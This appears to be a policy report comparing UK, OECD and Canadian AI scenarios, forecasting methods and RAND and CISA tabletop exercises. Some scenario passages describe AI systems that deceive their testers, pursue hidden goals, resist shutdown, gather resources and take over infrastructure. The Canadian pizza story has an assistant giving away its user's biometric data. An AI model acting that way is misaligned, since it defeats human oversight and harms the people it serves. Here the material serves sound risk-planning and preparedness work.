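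Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed support theory, which explains a related error. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* describes as a feeling of evidence that can come from knowledge, rules of thumb or anything else. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

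P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. When someone breaks a general description into specific cases, the total support usually rises, because the cases bring to mind reasons that the general description did not. This is the unpacking effect.

Suppose an official is considering whether AI will cause a serious hospital outage by 2030. In this example, which uses invented figures, "no outage" has a support of 4 and "an outage", as a general idea, has a support of 1. A workshop then produces vivid scenarios for three possible causes of the first outage: a cyberattack, a faulty update, and a foreign supplier withdrawing its model. Each cause now has a support of 0.5, and when the official compares any one of them with "anything else", "anything else" has a support of 4.5.

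| Question | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage? | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| First outage from a cyberattack? | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| First outage from a faulty update? | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| First outage from a withdrawn model? | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who studies expert prediction, described exercises in which experts worked through branching scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over one, the maximum possible total. Open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests, were more prone to this error than dogmatic ones because they took more of the scenarios seriously.

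Dividing every figure by 1.1 brings the total to 100%, but the chance of an outage is still 27%, compared with 20% before the workshop. If an outage would cost £500 million, the expected loss has risen from £100 million to £136 million, though nobody has learned anything new about hospitals. Two more outage scenarios at 10% each would raise the rescaled chance to 38%, so the estimate now depends on how many scenarios the group had time to write.

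The original 20% may also have been too low because the official had forgotten that a supplier could withdraw its model. The exercise is meant to fill such gaps. A total above 100% means that at least one figure is wrong, but it doesn't show which, so the official should compare the new estimates with the record of past outages before moving any money.

### Whether to attach probabilities to scenarios

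The British government and the OECD attach no likelihoods to their AI scenarios. Many scenario planners approve of this, because dividing 100% among an incomplete list of futures makes the percentages too high by an unknown amount. They also fear that officials who see 60% beside one scenario will plan for that one and skim the rest.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, write that a probability is only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on. An assessor who knows little about a danger may give it a low probability, and a reader may then dismiss it. Their example is the climate, which could be much more sensitive to carbon emissions than currently estimated because of undiscovered effects. They cite risk frameworks that require a judgement about the strength of the evidence alongside every probability.

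In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock accept that scenarios stretch the imagination, but think that a wide set gives a government too little to act on. RAND, for example, had published four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". A defence ministry cannot prepare equally for all of them and has to decide where to spend its money. Even if it refuses to discuss probabilities, it will rely on some, and nobody will be able to check them. Scoblic and Tetlock also expect readers to confuse plausibility with probability. A reader might think that a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

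Some planners already make rough judgements of probability. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that several guides recommend scenarios of roughly equal likelihood. By that standard, a set at 25%, 35% and 40% is acceptable but one at 1%, 10% and 89% is not. Planners who follow this advice have to estimate the probabilities, even if they leave them out of the published report.

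Derbyshire and colleagues ran a simulated scenario exercise about either further waves of coronavirus in the UK or the British housing market. They asked participants for high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths, and described the values they wanted as extreme but still "probable", extreme but still "plausible", or "surprising". The first two wordings produced similar values, so planners who replace probability with plausibility may gain much less freedom than they think. The word "surprising" produced more extreme answers. Using it in a workshop is easy, and an official looking for missing risk categories should probably do so. However, the experiment measured only how extreme the answers were, not whether they were more accurate.

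Scoblic and Tetlock want analysts to find short-term questions whose answers would help show which scenario is emerging, and then ask skilled forecasters for probabilities on those questions rather than on a whole scenario. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. For the "triumphant China" scenario, they suggest asking whether Chinese growth in 2023 would exceed 10%, and whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020. One answer means little, but if the forecasts for a varied group of questions all move the same way, the government has reason to reconsider its strategy before any of the events happen.

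Officials can use forecasts of near-term events to estimate how likely each scenario is, but the estimate depends on their own judgement of how likely the event is under each scenario. Suppose they have two scenarios for 2032, one in which anyone can download the best AI models and one in which developers keep them closed. They ask forecasters whether a leading developer will release its best model for download by the end of next year. The officials think a release is 60% likely if the world is heading for the open scenario and 20% likely if it is heading for the closed one. If *w* is the probability of the open scenario, the forecast should equal 0.6*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*). A forecast of 30% then implies that *w* is 25%, and a rise to 40% implies that *w* is 50%.

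But the officials chose the 60% and the 20% themselves. If the 20% should have been 10%, the same two forecasts would imply 40% and 60%. The equation also assumes that one of the two scenarios must come true, which scenario planners deny. The direction of movement is more reliable than the level, and it may be enough for officials to decide which part of their guidance to reread.

In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn the proposal into a working procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Teams break scenarios into drivers and observable signals, write questions about the signals most worth knowing, and revise the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption. One trial examined how AI would change once companies sold agents as desktop products. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert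 AI Panel has also regularly asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters for probabilities on questions about AI with fixed dates.

Such numbers would help more with the next year or two than with 2040. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guesswork three to five years out. The limit probably varies by subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range. AI does not look promising by that standard, given how quickly Cotra's forecast fell behind. Forecasts could help officials decide when to revise an existing category, but for long-term risks officials still have to rely on scenarios and on precautions that make sense without a reliable forecast.

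Forecasters also have trouble getting officials to listen. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, which favours using forecasts more, cites a study which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the results of the US intelligence tournament and a similar project. Wack made the same complaint about Shell's managers and the scenarios they were given.

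## How governments have built scenarios for AI

Forecasters can tell officials something about the next year or two of AI, but much less about 2030. Several public bodies have tried to cover that longer period by publishing sets of scenarios. The British set is the most useful to study, because officials built it in 2023, rebuilt it in 2026 and described their method both times. The OECD has produced a narrower, more numerical set, and a Canadian government foresight unit has presented its scenarios largely through comics.

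### The first British set

Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and officials wanted scenarios in time for it. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments helped to write the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The Office admitted that it might have missed some evidence and points of view because it worked quickly.

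The team began with 27 uncertain factors, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and how the public would feel about them. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties:

- **Capability:** what AI systems can do, and how fast that changes.
- **Ownership, access and constraints:** who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips or data run short.
- **Safety:** whether people can build reliable systems and understand how they work.
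- **Level and distribution of use:** how much people and businesses use AI, and for what.
- **Geopolitical context:** whether countries cooperate or come into conflict.

It also listed some developments that it treated as close to certain, for readers to assume in every scenario. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would keep improving for a few years, a handful of companies would stay at or near the front, and existing harms such as disinformation would get worse. These assumptions serve the same purpose as Wack's predetermined elements at Shell. A mistake in any of them would affect all five scenarios, so comparing the scenarios would not reveal it.

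For each critical uncertainty, the team then wrote down two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improved gradually and only answered prompts under human supervision. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence acted without human input, improved itself and set its own goals. The Office conceded that this was an "unrealistically binary" simplification, but it needed one to keep the numbers down. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team used morphological analysis to remove the implausible or incoherent ones, and 13 survived. The experts voted on those, and five became scenarios:

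- **Unpredictable Advanced AI.** Developers release highly capable but erratic open-source models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce.** Technology firms control capable, specialised systems that replace workers, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West".** Many different groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and criminals buy tools made for them.
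- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge.** Very general systems spread through the economy, and one may be so general that nobody can test it for every use.
- **AI Disappoints.** Progress is slower than people expected, and investors look elsewhere.

The vote was meant to select diverse and interesting scenarios. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing policies, but it does not favour the most likely futures, and eight combinations that had passed the consistency check were never developed into scenarios. The team then wrote full narratives and scored each one from 1 to 5 on every axis, which restored some of the intermediate positions that the use of extremes had excluded.

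The Office also had a research company test the scenarios with members of the public. Participants ranked safety above capability and found risks much easier to picture than benefits. The exercise was small and quick, and experts told the Office it would need a much larger public dialogue before designing rules.

The report carries the date January 2024, but the Office did not publish it until April 2025. A replacement followed about 14 months later.

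### What the Office changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June, prepared with the government's AI Security Institute and technology ministry. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that the best AI could finish half the time had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Chinese companies had taken the lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and US policy had moved from safety towards growth.

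The team decided its five uncertainties still captured the main questions, but it made some adjustments after peer review. It split labour displacement from adoption, because the old category mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. It moved shortages of chips and data from access to capability, because they affect capability more directly. It also renamed several categories. "Safety" became "Security", and "Geopolitics" became "Global cooperation".

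The change from Safety to Security also changed which risks the axis covers. The first set of scenarios put misuse of AI under level of use, while the second puts it under Security, together with the question of whether systems stay under human control. The old Safety axis also mentioned biased decisions, but neither end of the Security axis does. The Office does not list either change among its adjustments. Both matter to anyone using the scenarios to look for missing risk categories, especially since the Office had named work on bias in 2024 as one of a few actions that would help in every scenario.

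The team also wrote new end points for each axis:

| Uncertainty | Score of 1 in 2030 | Score of 5 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and learns from its mistakes |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems, and open-weight models are far behind | Many companies and countries compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
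| Security | Systems often act in unintended ways and evade control, and misuse is severe | Systems act as intended and stay under control, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs throughout business and daily life, with a great deal of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates few new roles |
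| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry continues, but countries agree on shared standards |

A high score means a good outcome for security but a bad one for jobs, so adding up the scores does not show whether a scenario is good or bad overall. The scores are also relative to the year the team set them. A capability score of 1 now describes AI substantially better than the systems of 2026, whereas in 2023 the low end of the scale described a chatbot that responded only when prompted.

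Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and five possible scores per axis would give 15,625. The Office does not describe a second round of elimination and voting. It rewrote the evidence and the narratives, tested them in workshops and peer review, and arranged the scenarios by how fast AI advances.

In two scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code but still needs human help with open-ended work. Share prices fall, populist parties campaign against AI, and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, AI capabilities are almost the same, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Businesses and criminals can both adapt these models cheaply, and the criminals generally stay ahead of cyber defences. Now and then people lose control of a system altogether, and it gathers resources and avoids being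 shut down.

In the next two scenarios, progress continues at its present pace, and AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including some projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, the law, social habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, and dangerous incidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and most businesses automate the jobs that can be done remotely. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and most of the profit leaves the UK.

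These pairs are the best feature of the new design. The AI in the two middle scenarios is nearly identical, so a user can see how much of the outcome depends on who owns the AI, how businesses use it and what governments agree to.

The remaining scenario, Take-Off, has no such counterpart. AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the best systems outperform experts at almost everything. The United States and China are in an arms race, so safety warnings are ignored. The leading system has developed hidden goals during training, deceives its testers, and controls critical infrastructure. In its outlook to 2040, the Office says such a system could, in the most extreme case, threaten human existence.

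### Comparing the old scores with the new

Annex C of the 2026 report matches each new scenario with the closest old one and explains the main changes. The scores below come from the 2026 narratives and the 2024 score table. An arrow marks a change.

| New scenario | Closest old scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Jobs | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 |
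| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

Annex C gives the change in access for Slow Burn as 1 to 2, but the score is 3 in both the narrative and the description of the scenario's chart. The 2 is probably left over from a draft. Annex C explains six of the ten changes in the table, including the change in Slow Burn's access. It leaves out the lower capability and security of Transformation Economy, and the higher access and lower adoption of Take-Off.

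These slips are small, and because the end points moved, a one-point change may mean little anyway. But a department that relied on the crosswalk to update older work would miss four changes and have no explanation for any of them.

A larger loss is that no scenario in the new set combines very powerful AI with open access. The Office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because both were about systems that people could not control. The old scenario scored 5 for both capability and access. Take-Off scores 5 for capability but 2 for access, because in that scenario the leading developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Open models are among the most advanced only in Open Frontier, the scenario with the lowest capability.

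The Office justifies this with its expectation that the most powerful systems will need so much money and computing power that a few companies will control them. But it also reports that open-weight models were only about three months behind closed ones, and says it is uncertain how that gap will change. An official who wants to know whether a rule for developers would still work after the release of a dangerous model should probably consult the old, archived scenario.

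Take-Off has a similar limitation. It is the only scenario with very rapid progress, and in it the leading system deceives everyone, so a reader could conclude that rapid progress leads to deception. No scenario in the set covers a take-off in which AI stays under control but gives one country or company enormous power.

### Why the scenarios leave out British policy

In both sets of scenarios, the UK government introduces no new AI policy before 2030. This is because officials could not learn what a licensing scheme for AI developers would achieve from a scenario that already included one. The scenarios are meant to show something similar to what auditors call inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, rather than the risk that remains afterwards.

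This choice made the 2024 scenarios gloomy. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so the Government Office for Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. In 2026 it added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

Leaving out policy also makes the narratives less believable as they go on. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession, crowds protest, and AI becomes the decisive political issue, yet the government does nothing new. The Office itself called it implausible that a British government would make no new policy until 2030. An official can accept this assumption for a test, but should not treat the resulting harm as a forecast.

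The rule is also difficult to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, allied countries, including the UK and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, have set shared safety standards. Public services have also been transformed, which is hard to imagine without decisions by ministers. This scenario, the most hopeful in the set, therefore depends on some of the policy that the Office meant to exclude. A team that tested a plan for international standards against it would find much of the plan already in place.

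Ignoring British policy makes the scenarios less realistic on some axes than on others. British policy has little influence on how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models, so leaving it out there makes almost no difference. Jobs, public services and the use of AI in hospitals depend much more on decisions made in London, so the scenarios are least realistic on the subjects where British officials have the most power.

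### How officials are meant to use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. One is backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards from 2030 to the present to identify what would have to happen at each step. They separate what the UK controls from what it can only influence. Suppose a team wants the shared safety standards of the Augmented Growth scenario, whose weak point is that nobody can confirm whether countries are complying. The team would need inspectors with a reliable method by 2030. Before that, it would need an agreement on what they may inspect, and earlier still, technical trials. The UK cannot impose the agreement, but it could fund the trials now.

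Policy stress-testing starts with a policy instead of a goal. Officials test it against all five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should change today. For example, they could test a rule that a named person must approve every decision an AI system makes about a loan, a benefit or a medical treatment.

The rule is easy to follow in Slow Burn, because the systems need regular human help anyway. In Open Frontier, thousands of organisations run their own modified models, and a regulator would struggle to find out whether anyone approves the models' decisions. People stay involved in Augmented Growth, but many workers depend on AI and are losing the skills needed to catch its mistakes. In Transformation Economy, people overrule AI less and less. In Take-Off, they approve almost everything, including recommendations they hardly understand, so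 every organisation could comply with the rule and still get no protection from it.

The test revealed a problem that a team would have missed if it had read only Slow Burn. It suggests keeping the rule and adding a check on the people who approve. In a benefits office, for example, auditors might plant errors to see whether the approvers catch them.

The third exercise introduces a shock. A policy that everyone expects to work might fail, for instance because nobody can test a very general AI system for all its possible uses. A trend might stop, such as if the big technology companies permanently fell behind. Something unexpected might also happen, and the Office gives the positive example of the whole world supporting the same safety standards. The example about technology companies challenges an assumption treated as nearly certain in the first set, which partly makes up for building that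 assumption into every scenario.

Officials are also supposed to ask how they would know which future is approaching and what they would need to measure. The Office lets them choose the signposts.

### What one department did with them

The 2026 report includes a case study by two officials at the Department of Health and Social Care. Their team adapted the existing uncertainties to health and care rather than writing new scenarios. For example, it took access to mean whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale, and which suppliers it would then depend on.

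The team assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It compared the scenarios' effects on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, sorted their answers by theme, and revised the scenarios.

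This careful work is the best public evidence that a department has used the British scenarios for more than a discussion. The team's choice of scenarios is open to question, though, because it left out two that would be expensive for a health service. These were Slow Burn, in which a hospital has cut staff or signed long contracts for AI that never becomes good enough, and Open Frontier, in which cyberattacks often disrupt critical infrastructure. The case study also ends once the scenarios are ready, so it does not show whether the department changed a policy.

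### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) draws on information up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and the OECD's expert group on AI futures reviewed the results. The paper covers only how capable AI will be, and includes ownership, international conflict and public opinion as possible causes of faster or slower progress.

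The paper has four scenarios, each with a historical parallel:

- **Progress Stalls.** AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster in a similar way around 1960.
- **Progress Slows.** AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. The parallel is antibiotics, where researchers made the easy discoveries by the 1960s.
- **Progress Continues.** AI completes many digital projects that take a person about a month, much as computer chips kept improving for five decades.
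- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. The cost of reading DNA fell at a similarly increasing rate after 2000.

Each scenario has a score on nine existing OECD indicators, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and physical manipulation, so that the scenarios can be compared. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Problem solving, for example, stays at 2 if progress stalls and reaches 3, 4 or 5 in the other scenarios. Physical manipulation lags, reaching only 4 even if progress accelerates.

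The main scenarios assume that the different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. That may well be wrong, so the paper adds eight variants. In "Forgetful AI", systems reason and create well but cannot retain what they learn on the job. In "Digital-Only AI", they are excellent at computer work but almost useless at physical tasks such as cooking. These variants may be more useful than the main scenarios for writing risk guidance, because they point to particular weaknesses. Forgetful AI, for instance, could repeat a mistake every day after its users had corrected it.

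The paper also lists reasons for and against each scenario, which the British narratives do not. The experts' expectations for 2030 fell within the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all of them considered a much wider range plausible.

### Working through the OECD's arithmetic

Hobbs and colleagues support the scenarios with projections of METR's task time horizon, which has doubled about every seven months for software tasks. They apply a simple rule to each scenario:

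- **Stalls:** the horizon doubles once more and then stays there.
- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- **Continues:** every doubling takes seven months.
- **Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

7 × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*) months

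where *r* is 1.3 for Slows and 0.9 for Accelerates. For Continues, the total is simply 7*n*. From October 2025 to June 2030 is 56 months, enough for exactly eight doublings at the constant rate.

The paper's projections start from OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success. The paper shows its projections for 80% success only as a chart, but prints figures for 50% success. The two middle columns below are therefore a separate calculation using the paper's rules, and the last column gives the printed figures.

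| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Calculated, 80% success (from 26 minutes) | Calculated, 50% success (from 137 minutes) | OECD's figure, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 52 minutes | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 4.7 | 11 hours | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 8 | 111 hours | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | About 17,000 hours | About 90,000 hours | Over 1 month |

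The calculation reproduces the printed figures if the OECD rounded down. It also reveals two problems with them. The text of the paper gives GPT-5's horizon at 50% success as 217 minutes, but the table beside it gives 137. METR's estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so the 217 seems to be that estimate with the hours and minutes run together. The printed projections fit 137 minutes.

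The other problem is that METR measures how long a person works on a task, but the OECD converts those hours into days by dividing by 24. Its "24 days" is 585 hours of work, or nearly 15 weeks at 40 hours a week. The projection stops at a "month", which is about 730 hours or more than four months of full-time work, because the OECD doubts that the measure is still meaningful at that length. An official who reads "24 days" as 24 eight-hour days will underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

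At an 80% success rate, the figure in the Progress Continues scenario is 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Most organisations would care more about this figure than the one for 50% success, since few would hand over a long project to a system that fails half the time.

The rule for acceleration cannot hold for long. Because each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, their total length approaches 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the formula produces an infinitely long task in August 2031. The paper calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and shows how much the date depends on it. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The slowdown is also more severe than it sounds, because the fifth doubling takes 20 months, compared with seven for the first.

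Projections for other kinds of work differ even more. By mid-2030, AI that operates a computer by sight could manage tasks of three minutes if progress stalls, three hours if it slows, and over a month if it continues. The paper rightly treats all these projections as one input among many. By about the time of publication, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already slightly above the lowest software figure.

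### Canada's comics and mock documents

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, took a very different approach in *Foresight on AI*, also from February 2026. Its staff reviewed the literature, spoke to officials and AI experts, and condensed 20 findings from an earlier report into four scenarios, without using axes or scores or eliminating combinations.

In one scenario, AI is everywhere and privacy has nearly gone. In others, people form close relationships with AI companions, institutions rely on AI that makes mistakes nobody answers for, or automation disrupts working life. The staff illustrate these themes with short stories and invented documents. A mother reads on a school's website that her son fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates. A father asks an AI assistant to order pizza and find a coupon, and later learns that it paid for the coupon with his biometric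 data. An insurance company writes to a customer in January 2035 to refund $8,634.74 that a faulty AI system had added to his premiums. A bad update from one supplier shuts down more than a million robots worldwide.

These scenes can help people who write risk categories by raising questions that don't come up easily when a team is scoring factors such as global cooperation. In the pizza story, an assistant follows its instructions and gives away something its user would never have agreed to sell. Many taxonomies list privacy separately from systems that act in unintended ways, so a drafter would have to decide where this harm belongs. The robot story raises the question of whether guidance for a single organisation can deal with a supplier that thousands of organisations share.

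The drawback is that all four scenarios could come true together, as aspects of one future more than alternatives, so checking that a policy works in all of them is a weak test. The story of the boy who fidgets may also make school surveillance seem more likely than dangers the scenarios don't depict. Policy Horizons Canada follows the scenarios with a list of implications for areas such as privacy, health, trust and employment, which at least gives officials something more systematic to work from.

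### Range, long-term risk and evidence of use

| | UK, 2026 | OECD | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Axes** | Six, with scores from 1 to 5 | One, the rate of progress, described with nine indicators | None |
| **Range** | From slower progress to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything | From a plateau at the level of 2025 to superintelligence | Four themes that could occur together |
| **Long-term risk** | Loss of control in two scenarios | Very capable AI, but little about its dangers | Mainly current and emerging risks on a larger scale |
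| **Evidence of use** | The Office's own statements and one department's case study | A contribution to an international safety report | None in the report itself |

The OECD scenarios cover the widest range, because only they include the possibility that progress stops. AI improves substantially even in Slow Burn, one of the British scenarios. The two sets agree closely at the fast end, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they were not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. The OECD also interviewed a specialist from the AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British scenarios. Both reports contain an almost identical sentence about what robots can do in the fastest scenario.

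The British scenarios are the most useful to drafters on long-term risk. Loss of control appears in Take-Off and also in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed and AI still needs human help with difficult work. If that is plausible, guidance should address loss of control before AI surpasses human experts. The OECD paper describes superintelligence as a variant but does not discuss what it might do, so drafters would have to identify the risks themselves. None of the Canadian scenarios depends on people losing control of AI on a large scale.

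Evidence of use is limited for all three. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its scenarios to test policies and still ask for them. Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in workshops for the new set, which shows interest. The OECD says that *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, so other experts have used it, but this does not show that it influenced a ministry's decision. Policy Horizons thanks several interdepartmental committees for their guidance but gives no example of a department that acted on its scenarios.

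The Office could keep a better record without much difficulty if it asked each department that borrows the scenarios to write down its plan before and after using them, and then published what changed.

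## Tabletop exercises and simulations on AI risk

In the British scenarios, the government makes no new AI policy before 2030, so readers don't see how ministers would respond to events. A tabletop exercise is almost entirely about the response. Officials or experts work through a simulated event in a structured discussion and decide what they would do. If an AI system evades control, they have to say who would switch it off, under what legal power and how soon, whereas people reading a scenario can easily agree that someone should.

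### How an exercise runs

RAND has published detailed accounts of its "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises on advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one storyline, Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. They played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US President on national security. Each player spoke for an assigned department but did not have to imitate anyone who had led it. The facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor.

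1. **Opening situation.** An expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and nobody knows who is behind it.
2. **First decisions.** The players question the expert, discuss their options and agree on advice to the President.
3. **New information.** The story jumps forward a week. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories, and they do not communicate.
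4. **Second decisions.** The players advise the President again.
5. **Review.** The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to ask what could have prevented the crisis. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all the runs.

The designers set the story only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that politics and technology would be largely unchanged, so players could rely on existing laws, agencies and equipment. The British scenarios look years further ahead, but officials could not use this kind of exercise to test a 2030 chain of command without inventing most of it.

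### What the players found missing

All four groups argued about who had launched the attack, because the answer determined whether to mobilise against China or cooperate closely with it, and a government could not do both. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

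Many taxonomies separate misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, from loss of control. The distinction helps an organisation assess a system in advance, but the players could not tell which category the crisis belonged to until a week after it began. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. Guidance that ties each emergency action to a particular cause would not have given them any steps to take in the first week.

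Every group also wanted to shut down the machines at risk, but players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one quickly with the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable any other kind. In two runs, players raised concerns about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

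One group also pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to communicate. Two groups discussed what the public should do but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. All the groups wanted a way to contact Beijing about a rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

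Smith and colleagues turned these discussions into a list of capabilities to build and plans to write, but they do not report that any agency has acted on it. They intend to repeat the scenario and give some players a missing capability, such as rapid attribution of the attack, to see how much it helps. This test may be more informative than the first four runs.

### When players disagree about definitions

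*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the same series, summarises six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots storyline, which does not involve an attack. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asks the US government for direct support because one of its systems has crossed a threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

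The players' advice depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also had no way to check the company's claim. If guidance uses a term such as AGI without a test for it, officials will supply their own definitions in a crisis and favor different policies as a result.

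The largest of the three published sets of exercises concerns biology. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether governments should restrict the AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, a choice that anyone writing guidance on biological risk also has to make.

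### From exercise to playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, has also run AI exercises. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from an information-sharing body for water utilities, describes the first, a four-hour session on 13 June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. It was the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents.

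The storyline CISA published covered phishing messages written with AI and an attacker who tricks an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model onto the company's systems, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. The difficult decisions in such a case are whether to tell the government, other companies or the public, and what to tell them about a model the company may not understand. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aim as finding out what organisations need to share after an AI incident, beyond the usual details of a cyberattack.

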